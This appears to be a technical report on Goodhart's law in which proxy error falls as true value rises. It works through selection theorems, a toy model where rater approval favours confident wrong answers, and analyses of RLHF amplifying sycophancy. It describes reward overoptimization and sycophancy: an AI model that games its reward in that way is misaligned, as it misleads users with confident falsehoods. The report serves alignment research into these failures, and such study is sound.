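# Proxy error that is negatively correlated with true value in models of Goodhart's law

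## Proxies, errors and strong selection when the two are independent

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law comes from economics, and machine learning researchers took it up because they constantly train systems on scores that stand in for something harder to measure. In much of the mathematical work on the law, researchers split such a score into the true value and an error, then study what happens to the value when someone selects the candidates with the highest scores. The result depends on how value and error vary together, and most theorems assume they are independent. This report is about errors that tend to be largest where the value is lowest, as when people approve of confident wrong answers. It starts with the theorems about independent errors because they provide a baseline.

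Suppose an employer hires on interview scores. The true value, V, is how well an applicant would do the job, on a scale from 0 to 100. The proxy, U, is the interview score. An applicant who would do the job at 60 but talks well enough to score 75 has an error, X, of +15. In general, X is defined as U minus V, so U = V + X holds whatever the source of the error. (Some papers call V "G", for goal, or "gold reward", and write M for the proxy.) OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the same arrangement for language models. People have to check carefully whether a response is helpful or a claim is accurate, so the company trains a reward model to predict human preferences and uses its score instead.

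### Ways of pressing on a proxy

The simplest way to apply pressure is to keep every candidate with U at or above a threshold t. Setting t is the same as setting the selected fraction p, the share of candidates kept. An employer who interviews 1,000 people and hires the top 10 has p = 1%.

Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It behaves much like a threshold with p near 1/n. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of candidates average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages about 2.5.

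Exponential reweighting keeps every candidate, but multiplies each one's probability by e^(βU) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures the selection pressure. With β = 0.1, a ten-point lead in score multiplies a candidate's probability relative to another's by e, about 2.7. This method is closely connected to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The distribution that best trades off score against penalty is the starting distribution reweighted in this way, with β equal to one over the weight of the penalty.

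Whichever method the selector uses, the quantity of interest is the true gain, which is expected V after selection minus expected V before. Comparing this gain with the gain in an independent benchmark shows the effect of a relation between error and value. The benchmark keeps the same distributions of V and X but pairs them at random, as if someone shuffled the applicants' errors and dealt them out again.

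### Heavy and light tails

Under the benchmark, the result of strong selection depends almost entirely on how quickly large errors become rare. One way to measure this is the probability that a quantity above some level exceeds that level by at least one unit.

| Distribution | Already above 4 | Already above 10 | Already above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.9% | 0.0025% | effectively 0 |
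| Exponential, tail e^(−x) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√x) | 79% | 86% | 95% |
| Power law, tail x^(−3) | 51% | 75% | 97% |

With a normal distribution, each one-unit increase in x divides P(X > x) by a larger factor than the last. With a power law, the factor shrinks and approaches 1 as x grows. The exponential is the borderline case, where the factor is constant. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines X as heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. This means that a heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential, while a light tail falls off at least as fast as some exponential.

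### Heavy-tailed error: the gain disappears

The result that gave this line of work its vocabulary is due to Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They gave the proof in a follow-up the same month, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, and the 2024 paper restates it. Let V and X be independent and let V have a finite mean. Suppose X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: for two independent draws, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2. (In words, a huge total nearly always comes from a single huge draw, and there are two draws that could supply it.) Suppose finally that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some power p greater than 1 (an exponent here, not the selected fraction). Then

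E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Expected value returns to where it stood before anyone selected anything.

In a simple example, one applicant in a thousand is excellent, with V = 1, and everyone else has V = 0. The probability that the error exceeds x falls as x^(−3). To clear a threshold of 10, an ordinary applicant needs an error above 10 and an excellent one needs an error above 9. The excellent applicant is only (10/9)³ ≈ 1.37 times as likely to clear it, so excellent applicants make up about 0.14% of those selected, compared with 0.1% of all applicants. At a threshold of 100, their share is 0.103%. Applicants who clear a high threshold do so because of very large errors, which are about as common among excellent applicants as among everyone else.

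The gain need not be small at every threshold. If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X has the same power-law tail starting at 1, then expected V is about 1.0 at a threshold of 2 and 1.3 at a threshold of 3. It then drops to 0.8 at 5, 0.3 at 10 and 0.03 at 100, so extreme selection loses almost all of the gain. Thomas and Kwa describe the same rise and fall in an example where value and error both have heavy tails and the error's tail is heavier. Someone who tests a proxy only under mild selection would see only the rise.

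The proof follows the same intuition. Conditional on U ≥ t, each value v of V carries a weight proportional to its original density times P(X > t − v), the chance that the error makes up the difference. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* splits the range of v into four regions with the help of a function h(t) that grows to infinity, but slowly:

- Where v lies below −h(t), such low values are rare to begin with and need an even larger error, so they contribute almost nothing.
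- Where v lies between −h(t) and h(t), the tail of X is so flat near t that all these values get nearly the same weight. The distribution of V keeps its shape, and this region holds nearly all the probability.
- Where v lies between h(t) and t − h(t), value and error would both have to be moderately large. With a subexponential error that is much less likely than one enormous error.
- Where v lies above t − h(t), value does the work by itself, and its tail is too light for that to happen often.

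The last region is also the reason for the power p. Candidates there have values of about t, so they contribute roughly t · P(V > t) / P(X > t) to the average. Even if such candidates are rare, their large values still affect the mean unless P(V > t) is smaller than P(X > t) by more than a factor of t.

If V has a much heavier tail than X, expected X returns to its mean and the high score comes entirely from value, even if X is itself heavy-tailed. Thomas and Kwa apply this to a scheme in which people sample random documents until one gets a very high human rating as a research plan for AI safety. In their model, for the plan to beat a random one, the rating errors must not be heavy-tailed if plan quality is light-tailed, and must not be much heavier-tailed than quality if quality is heavy-tailed. Because nobody knows which kind of tail plan quality has, they advise making the errors light-tailed.

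Their name for this outcome, "catastrophic Goodhart", can easily mislead, because it means a true gain of zero rather than harm. One reader of the post objected that ending up where you began is hardly a catastrophe. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill entirely while learning another. They added that the starting point may itself be bad, since a model no better aligned after training than before is a poor result for its developer. The reply is a fair defence of their concern, but a weaker defence of the name. The distinction between zero gain and harm matters a good deal once errors depend on value, because the true gain can then be negative.

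### Light-tailed error: the gain grows without limit

If the same thousand applicants instead have normal errors with standard deviation 1, an excellent applicant is 110 times as likely as an ordinary one to pass a threshold of 5, and about 10% of those selected are excellent. At a threshold of 10, an excellent applicant is nearly 15,000 times as likely to pass, and 94% of those selected are excellent. This happens because an ordinary applicant needs one more unit of error to pass than an excellent one does, and that extra unit becomes much less probable as the threshold rises.

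The theorem assumes that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, which makes the tail of X lighter than every exponential. If V is independent of X, has a finite mean and has no upper bound, then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity, whatever the shape of V's tail. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this by comparing candidates with V below an arbitrary target c to those with V above c + 1. The latter need at least one unit less of error to pass the threshold. By the assumption on X, this advantage grows without limit as t rises, and it eventually outweighs the initial rarity of such candidates. The low group's share of those selected therefore shrinks to zero. The rest all have V of at least c, so expected V ends up above c. Since c was arbitrary, expected V grows without bound.

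An exactly exponential error shows why the condition has to be this strict. Its tail counts as light, but each extra unit of error always divides the tail probability by e. Strong selection therefore multiplies the relative weight of each value v by e^v, and this factor doesn't grow as the threshold rises. If V is standard normal, its expected value rises only to 1.

When V and X are independent, exponential reweighting on the proxy gives V exactly the distribution it would have under reweighting on V itself, provided that the average of e^(βU) is finite. This is because e^(β(V+X)) equals e^(βV) times e^(βX), and the error factor averages out. Kwa and colleagues prove a corresponding result for RLHF. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V is unbounded, expected V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as the KL penalty goes to zero. (They write β for the penalty, so a small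 β in their notation means strong pressure.) Strictly, the argument needs tails lighter than every exponential, as the normal's are, because otherwise the reweighted distribution stops existing at some finite pressure. With a heavy-tailed proxy, it does not exist at any pressure, which is one sign of the problem with KL penalties discussed in the section on bounds.

### Why independent error cannot push value below its mean

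If error is independent of true value, selecting on the proxy can at worst produce zero gain in average true value. A candidate of value v passes the threshold t if their error is at least t − v. The chance of that is P(X ≥ t − v), which never decreases as v rises, because a better candidate can pass with a lower error. Selection therefore multiplies the distribution of V by a weight that never decreases in v, and such a weight cannot lower the average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a slightly different argument, which holds the error fixed at some x. Keeping only candidates with V ≥ t − x cannot lower the mean of V, and since this is true for every x, it is also true on average over x.

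So the bound holds at every threshold and therefore also in the limit. It also holds for best-of-n and exponential reweighting, because in both a higher score never lowers a candidate's weight. The tails determine how much of the gain remains, but the bound does not depend on them.

The argument does require that the chance of a given error be the same for every candidate. If errors depend on value, the chance of passing becomes P(X ≥ t − v | V = v). This can be larger for bad candidates than for good ones, because a worse candidate needs a bigger error to pass but may also be far more likely to have it.

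### What "negatively correlated" can mean

Negative dependence means that larger errors tend to go with lower true value before any selection. The definition specifies "before any selection" because selecting on the proxy U creates a negative correlation between true value V and error X even when they were independent, since candidates with lower value need larger errors to reach the threshold.

In the most familiar version, the average error falls as value rises. For example, interviewers might overrate weak applicants by 10 points on average and underrate strong ones by 5. This narrows the gap between their scores, so selecting the same fraction of applicants yields less value. If the average error falls by more than a point for each point of value, better applicants get lower scores on average, and the employer would do better to reverse the ranking. A negative correlation between error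 and value is a much weaker condition than a negative correlation between proxy and value. The covariance of the proxy U with the value V is the variance of V plus the covariance of the error X with V, so the proxy still correlates positively with value when the covariance of X with V is only mildly negative.

Extreme errors can also be more common at low true value even when the average error is zero throughout. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* contains an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of value and strong selection still does worse than chance. In a similar example, V has density ½e^(−|v|) and mean 0. Everyone with V ≥ 0 is scored exactly right, and everyone below 0 gets an error of plus or minus e^(|v|/3) with equal probability. The average error is zero at every v, and the correlation between V and the error X is exactly zero. At a threshold of 100, practically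 everyone who passes has V below −14, and expected V is about −15. Shuffling the same errors at random gives the independent benchmark, where expected V is about +0.06, and even a perfectly measured correlation coefficient would not reveal this difference.

Finally, the dependence may hold only among ordinary candidates. Suppose weak applicants oversell themselves by up to 10 points, but errors above 30 come only from clerical slips, which affect good and bad applicants alike and have a heavy tail. An employer hiring the top third would do worse than under the benchmark, but one hiring the top millionth would select on clerical slips and get an average applicant, as under the benchmark. A correlation measured among ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to the results of very strong selection.

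### The dispute over independence

Readers of the 2023 post soon criticized its independence assumption. Leo Gao, whose experiments with reward models the post cites, commented that he thought such a failure was much more likely to come from errors that depend on value than from independent errors with heavy tails. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, developed the objection in a longer review. She praised the post's use of actual mathematics but found independence implausible, because she did not expect a proxy's errors in unfamiliar circumstances to behave like random noise. People choose a proxy because it tracks value in familiar circumstances, she argued, and in unfamiliar ones it may be unrelated to value or even anticorrelated with it. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifeless imitations of people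 far outnumber real ones. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal is a work of superhuman manipulation.

Thomas and Kwa acknowledge in the post that value and error will not be independent in reality. More ambitious plans probably have both larger effects and larger evaluation errors, while some very good plans, such as formal proofs, may be easier to check than most. But accurate scores at high true values do not help if the extreme errors are all at low true values, as the −15 above shows.

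Independence cannot simply be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error is light-tailed at each given level of V. In the comments, Thomas said he would not be surprised to see a theorem that selection keeps working under this assumption if V is also reasonably well behaved, but a counterexample in the same thread rules out the simplest version. Let V be normal with standard deviation 1. Let the error be normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The evaluator is unbiased and every conditional error is light-tailed, yet under strong selection nearly everyone who passes comes from the middle band, and expected V cannot rise above 1. (The comment gave the limit as 0, but it is 1 because a light-tailed error still favours the top of the band. Either limit rules out unbounded growth.) If the error had been independent of V, with standard deviation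 2 everywhere, expected V would have grown without limit. That growth is lost because the evaluator is *more* accurate about the best candidates, who would otherwise have relied on lucky errors as much as anyone. Kwa and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and that the intuitively obvious ways of weakening it make the theorems false.

None of this yet derives unlimited loss from a simple, plausible assumption. Replying to a reader who disliked the word "catastrophic", the authors wrote that independent errors cannot bring expected value below its starting point. A model in which value falls to minus infinity must therefore assume some dependence between error and value, and they could not think of a simple enough assumption. They thought failures of this kind were more important overall, but studied the independent case because it was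 more surprising that anything could go wrong there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem on unlimited loss, covered later with the heavy-tailed proofs, supplies one such assumption.

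## An exact small model of approval that rewards confident wrong answers

Selection on a proxy can do harm even when values are bounded and selection pressure is finite, as an example with only four kinds of answer shows. The example and its numbers were invented for this report. A language model answers factual questions, and a rater's approval score is the proxy.

| Kind of answer | Share | True value V | Approval U | Error X |
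|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.35 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Correct and hedged | 0.35 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.05 | −2 | 8 | 10 |

A hedged wrong answer is merely useless, but people act on a confident one, hence the −2. The rater likes confidence, which adds two points to a correct answer and five to a wrong one. The rater is still fairly good at the job: correct answers get 6 points on average and wrong ones 3.8. (All the errors are positive because the zero point of the approval scale is arbitrary. Only differences between them matter.)

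Average value is 0.60, average approval 5.35 and average error 4.75. The product of value and error averages 2.50, so their covariance is 2.50 − 0.60 × 4.75 = −0.35. The product of value and approval averages 3.40, so their covariance is 3.40 − 0.60 × 5.35 = +0.19. Error and value are therefore negatively correlated, while approval still rises with value overall.

Now apply best-of-n selection to these answers. A hedged wrong answer wins only if all n draws are of that kind, which has probability 0.25ⁿ. A confident wrong answer wins whenever at least one turns up, with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Correct answers win the rest of the time, so

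expected V = (0.95ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ) − 2(1 − 0.95ⁿ) = 3 × 0.95ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ − 2.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | 70% | 84% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| Confident wrong answers kept | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| Expected V | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.68 | −1.89 |
| Expected V, errors paired at random | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

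The second draw helps because it removes most of the hedged wrong answers, whose share drops from 25% to about 6%. The share of correct answers rises by 14 percentage points, which adds 0.14 to expected value. The share of confident wrong answers rises by 4.75 points, which subtracts 0.095, for a net gain of 0.045. After that, few hedged wrong answers are left to remove, and each further draw may produce a confident wrong answer, which usually displaces a correct one and lowers the value by 3. By the third draw, expected value is down to 0.56, below its starting point, and it tends to −2 as the number of draws grows.

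Accuracy would be a misleading check here. With best-of-four, accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, but expected value falls from 0.60 to 0.44 because the remaining mistakes, though fewer, are mostly of the more harmful kind.

The last row of the table is the benchmark in which error is independent of true value, with ties broken at random. An error of 10 falls on a correct answer 70% of the time. A correct answer with an error of 10 gets the highest possible score, 11, so expected value tends to +1 as n grows. It dips slightly on the way because useless and harmful answers with an error of 10 also outscore most correct ones, but it never drops below 0.60. At n = 16, changing only how errors are paired with true values changes expected value by 1.5.

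### The covariance identities

Two exact formulas explain this rise and fall. They come from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even if it is false. The paper follows a statistic g, typically an indicator of such endorsement, and calculates how its average shifts as a developer optimizes a model against a reward r. The formulas hold for any bounded statistic, good or bad, so V can take the place of g, with approval U as the reward. For exponential reweighting the result is

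E_β[V] − E[V] = Cov(V, e^(βU)) / E[e^(βU)],

where E_β is the average after reweighting and everything on the right refers to the original answers. The derivation is short. The reweighted average is E[V·e^(βU)] / E[e^(βU)], where the denominator (the normalizer) makes the new probabilities add up to one. Subtracting E[V] and putting both terms over the same denominator leaves E[V·e^(βU)] − E[V]·E[e^(βU)] on top, which is the definition of a covariance.

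In the four-answer example at β = 1, the covariance is −216.2 and the normalizer is 589.8. Dividing the first by the second gives a shift of −0.37, so expected value falls from 0.60 to 0.23. Under the independent benchmark, expected value rises to 0.87 at the same β.

For best-of-n the formula is

E_n[V] − E[V] = n · Cov(V, Q^(n−1)).

Q is an answer's reward quantile, the probability that a new draw scores no higher. An answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability Q^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so E_n[V] = n · E[V·Q^(n−1)]. Because Q is uniform between 0 and 1, Q^(n−1) has mean 1/n, and subtracting E[V] gives E_n[V] − E[V] = n · Cov(V, Q^(n−1)).

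The proof assumes that the top-scoring draw is almost surely unique, but with only four kinds of answer, ties are common. Without a correction for ties, the formula gives an increase of about 3 in the share of confident wrong answers at n = 64, which is impossible for a probability. Breaking ties at random fixes this by spreading each kind evenly over its own band of quantiles. From lowest approval to highest, the bands are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.60, 0.60 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 1. For n = 2, the covariance of V with Q is then 0.0225, and doubling it gives the gain of 0.045 in the table.

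### Why weak and strong pressure can disagree

Under weak pressure (small β), e^(βU) is close to 1 + βU, so the shift in expected value is close to β · Cov(V, U), which is 0.19β in the example. Under the benchmark, Cov(V, U) equals the variance of V, 0.54, so the gain is close to 0.54β. To first order, the dependence between error and value therefore changes the gain by β times their covariance, or −0.35β.

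In this example, optimization must be very weak for the approximation to hold. At β = 0.1 the predicted gain is 0.019, but the true gain is 0.012. Expected value peaks at 0.613 near β = 0.14 and falls back to 0.60 by about β = 0.27. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the slope at any β is the covariance of the statistic with the reward *after* reweighting at that β. In the example this covariance falls from +0.19 at the start to −0.69 at β = 1. The positive covariance came largely from the hedged wrong answers, which have low approval and low value. Once most of them are gone, the remaining differences in approval are mainly between correct answers and confident wrong ones, and the wrong ones get more approval. A developer who measured the covariance only once, before training, would miss the change of sign.

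As β grows, a group's average weight e^(βU) depends increasingly on its highest rewards. If there are two groups and one starts with share p, its share changes by p(1 − p) times its average weight minus the other group's, divided by the normalizer, or p(1 − p)(its average weight − the other group's average weight)/normalizer. The group with the higher average reward gains share when β is small, but the group with the highest rewards gains share when β is large, even if those rewards are rare. In the example, correct answers have the larger average weight at β = 1, by 623 to 514, but at β = 2 the wrong answers' average weight is 2.4 times that of the correct answers.

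The reversal can also go the other way. In a case that Shapira and colleagues construct, every sycophantic answer has reward 1, and corrections have reward 0 except for a few with a high reward. If one correction in a hundred gets a reward of 10, corrections average only 0.1, so weak pressure increases sycophancy. Above roughly β = 0.39, the rare excellent corrections outweigh the sycophantic answers, and sycophancy falls. In both examples, the answers with the highest rewards determine the outcome, and those answers need not be bad.

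The paper concludes from the factor p(1 − p) that amplification effectively vanishes when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge and almost never agrees with a false belief. This is right for a given moderate optimization pressure. But if the rare answer has the highest reward, its rarity only delays the harm as pressure increases. If confident wrong answers were a hundred times rarer in the four-answer example, best-of-n would need about a hundred times as many draws to find them as often. Exponential reweighting would need a β larger by about 4.6 to give them the same odds against confident correct answers.

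Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, while exponential reweighting depends on their size. If the rater gave confident wrong answers 10 points instead of 8, the order would stay the same, so expected V under best-of-n would not change for any n, and the improvement at n = 2 would remain. But the covariance of V with approval would drop from +0.19 to −0.07, so exponential reweighting would lower expected V from the first step.

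### From biased raters to a biased reward

Optimization can amplify an existing tilt in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to the comparisons developers use to train reward models. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better. The developer then fits rewards that predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters choose y over y′ is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). The difference between the two rewards, r(y) − r(y′), therefore equals the log-odds that raters choose y. If they choose y 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

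When the user states a false belief in a prompt, the answers can be divided into those that agree and those that correct it. The paper's bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over pairs with one answer of each type. If comparisons are unlimited, the reward model can assign any score to any answer, and the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form exactly, then the difference in learned reward between any two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first. B therefore equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. If B is positive, agreeing answers get more reward on average, and weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

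Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time for every mixed pair, and the model starts out agreeing half the time. The model then agrees 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters' rate, and 88% of the time at β = 5, which is far above it.

B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same question. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side therefore doesn't remove it. The paper suggests two causes. Raters may find agreement more supportive, even when they don't share the belief, or they may hold the same misconception as the user. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so the paper conjectures that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating.

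The step from raters' preferences to reward can fail in two ways. First, a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive B, because B averages log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 70% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 63% of mixed comparisons, yet B is −0.16. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any size of majority, but they may offer little protection in practice. With these numbers, the exception disappears above about β = 0.04, because the typical agreeing answer still has a higher reward than any correction and soon dominates the exponential average.

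The other weak point is the assumption that the preferences fit the model. The paper gives an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences where B = +0.32, yet the best-fitting rewards are slightly lower for agreeing answers than for corrections. It also proves that if all the preference probabilities for mixed pairs, actual and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. B is 0.22 when raters choose the agreeing answer about 55.5% of the time on every mixed pair.

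A positive B is a stronger condition than negative dependence between error and value. It means that, on prompts with a false belief, the raters' errors are large enough to reverse the average ranking of the two groups. In the four-answer example they are not. If approval were a Bradley–Terry reward, the same statistic would favour *correct* answers by 2.2, a very good result for the raters, and strong selection would still end with nothing but confident wrong answers. B settles the direction under weak pressure, which is why the paper uses it, but it cannot certify a reward for strong optimization. (The paper's experiments on existing reward models, and a penalty on agreement that it derives from the same formulas, belong to later sections.)

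### A published example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) contains a similar example. The paper is mainly about whether developers should build preferences into training or apply them afterwards. Its model of a faulty reward puts 60% of the weight on an output's true acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature that raters like.

| Output | Share | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
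|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Expected acceptability starts at 0.743 and tends to 0.4 under unlimited pressure, because the worst output has the highest reward. Gans notes that reward and acceptability covary positively at the start. Their correlation is 0.88, high enough that most people would consider reward an excellent proxy. The error's covariance with acceptability is −0.015, so the dependence is again negative. If errors were paired with acceptability at random, expected acceptability would tend to 0.9.

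Gans reports only the starting point and the limit, but the choice of how hard to optimize also depends on the path between them. Under exponential reweighting, expected acceptability first climbs to 0.86, near β = 29, and does not fall below its starting value until about β = 121. The third output starts with a 2% share and leads the first by only 0.02 in reward, so it takes a large β to overcome that small share. The size of the lead does not affect best-of-n, under which expected acceptability peaks at 0.84 with four draws and falls below its starting value at 19. The same reward can therefore be safe over a wide range of one kind of optimization pressure and fail fairly early under another.

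His general formula also shows where the dependence enters. In the terms used here, exponential reweighting multiplies the probability of each value v by

e^(βv) · E[e^(βX) | V = v].

The first factor always favours better answers. The second is the average exponential weight of the errors at value v. If error is independent of value, the second factor is the same for every v and cancels. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the first factor favours a correct answer over a confident wrong one by 20 to 1, but the second favours the wrong one by 96 to 1. Gans mentions a change between the rating data and the conditions of use as one route to harm. Such a change is not necessary, because harm occurs in his three-output example even though the outputs' shares, acceptabilities and rewards stay fixed.

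### What gradient training adds to selection

The formulas above describe where a given amount of selection ends up. A developer who trains a model by small gradient steps follows a path instead, and may stop long before its end. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this path in a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite list of answers, exact gradients and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each answer has a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that logit. If the answers have no features in common, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

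π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and the bracket is its advantage. Under exponential reweighting, by contrast, raising β lifts each logit in proportion to its reward, however rare the answer is.

The extra factor π(y) makes the logits of rare answers change more slowly. In the four-answer example, the average approval is 5.35 at the start. The logit of confident correct answers initially grows at a rate of 0.35 × 1.65 = 0.58, while that of confident wrong answers grows at only 0.05 × 2.65 = 0.13, although their approval is higher. Early training therefore moves mainly towards the good answers. By contrast, exponential reweighting raises the odds of confident wrong answers against confident correct ones from the first step.

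Shang and colleagues prove that faulty rewards on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect over any fixed training time T. The guarantee is weak because the permitted starting probability of those answers shrinks like e^(−10T) for features of length one. For T = 1, rewards that are off by at most 2 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the guarantee requires the affected answers to start with a combined probability below about 5 in 10 million. The actual effect may be much smaller than the bound allows.

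Their main theorem shows how training can stall near a mediocre answer. Suppose one answer has the highest reward but is very rare, a mediocre answer is common, and the rest are bad. Training first concentrates on the mediocre answer. Once the average reward is close to that answer's reward, training barely reinforces it further, but by then the best answer has become even rarer. In a numerical example, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. Training on these accurate rewards stalls near the mediocre answer, while training on a false reward of −1 for that answer moves directly to the best one. This false reward is the beneficial error in the paper's title. If p₀ is the best answer's starting probability, the time to reach it is at least of order p₀^(−14/13) with the accurate reward and at most of order p₀^(−1) with the false one. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit as p₀ shrinks, but slowly.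 Ignoring constants, it reaches ten only when p₀ is 10^(−13).

The benefit is faster progress than training on the true reward, so the comparison differs from the one with independent errors. The same mathematics applies to a proxy that gives its highest reward to a rare bad answer. If a common good answer has the second-highest reward, training can stall there for a long time, and a developer who stops during the stall gets a good model despite the bad reward. The theorem requires the highest-reward answer to start with a probability below a threshold that is at most about 1.4%, so it does not cover the 5% in the four-answer example. The stall only delays the failure, because in this simplified setting long enough training still reaches the highest-reward answer. The opposite case is worse, because the model can get stuck on a common bad answer with the second-highest reward even though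 the best answer has the highest reward.

There is some evidence of stalling in real models. The same team trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version gave half a point for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave nothing unless the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. In other runs, partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed, so the theory does not predict every case.

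The assumption that answers share no features is the one most likely to fail for confident wrong answers. When features overlap, each answer's logit also moves with the pull on similar answers, in proportion to the overlap. Suppose that in the four-answer example the two confident kinds have features of length one with an overlap of 0.5, and nothing else overlaps. The pull on confident correct answers then adds 0.29 to the growth rate of confident wrong ones, more than twice the 0.13 they get from their own reward. In this case, training on confident correct answers does more to spread confident wrong ones than the rater's mistakes do directly.

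## Proofs for normally distributed value and error

In the four-answer example, approval and value start with a positive covariance, but strong selection makes it negative. This cannot happen if value and error are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two is normally distributed. A few lines of algebra then give an exact formula for the true gain, for any covariance between value and error. The formula shows when negative dependence between them is harmful.

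### The formula for the gain

Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. The proxy U = V + X then has variance s = a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c. To simplify the algebra, let V and X have mean zero.

Now split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder R:

V = kU + R, with k = (a + c)/s.

With this k, the covariance of R with U is (a + c) − ks = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the average of R is zero at every score. Therefore

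E[V | U = u] = u(a + c)/s.

Anyone who selects on the score alone raises expected V by k times the rise in the expected score. In best-of-n selection, the top score averages √s · m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred). The true gain is therefore

(a + c)/√s · m_n.

For an employer who keeps the top fraction p, the mean of the top p of a standard normal replaces m_n. This mean is 2.67 for the top 1%. The gain per unit of selection, (a + c)/√s, equals the standard deviation of V times the correlation between V and U. Two proxies that correlate equally well with value therefore give the same gain, even if their errors differ.

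Reweighting a joint normal distribution by e^(βU) raises the mean of V by β(a + c) and leaves all variances and covariances unchanged. The formula for the increase, β times the covariance of U and V, is exact here at every β, whereas in the four-answer example it was a good approximation only under very weak pressure. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is β²s/2, so a developer who allows a divergence of D raises the mean of V by (a + c)/√s · √(2D). The factor (a + c)/√s is the same as in best-of-n.

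When c = 0, the formula for E[V | U = u] is standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove it for independent normal error and show that it holds approximately for independent error of any shape if value is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) assumes independent normal noise to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers to the true reward lost when a developer optimizes against that model.

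For best-of-n, that connection requires joint normality but not independence. The chance that the proxy ranks a random pair correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between U and V. Accuracy on pairs therefore determines ρ, and ρ determines the gain, measured in standard deviations of V. A proxy that ranks 75% of pairs correctly has ρ = 0.71, and best-of-100 selection using that proxy gains 1.77 standard deviations for any c.

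### Where the sign turns

The gain has the same sign as a + c, so selection lowers expected value when c is below −a. The average error at value v is (c/a)v, so in that case the average error falls by more than one point for each point of value. The magnitude of c is at most √(ab), so c can be below −a only if b is greater than a, that is, only if the errors vary more than the values.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 4, so that the errors have twice the standard deviation of the values.

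| c | Correlation of V and X | Correlation of V and U | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain from best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 65% | 1.12 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.63 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.35 | 38% | −0.89 |

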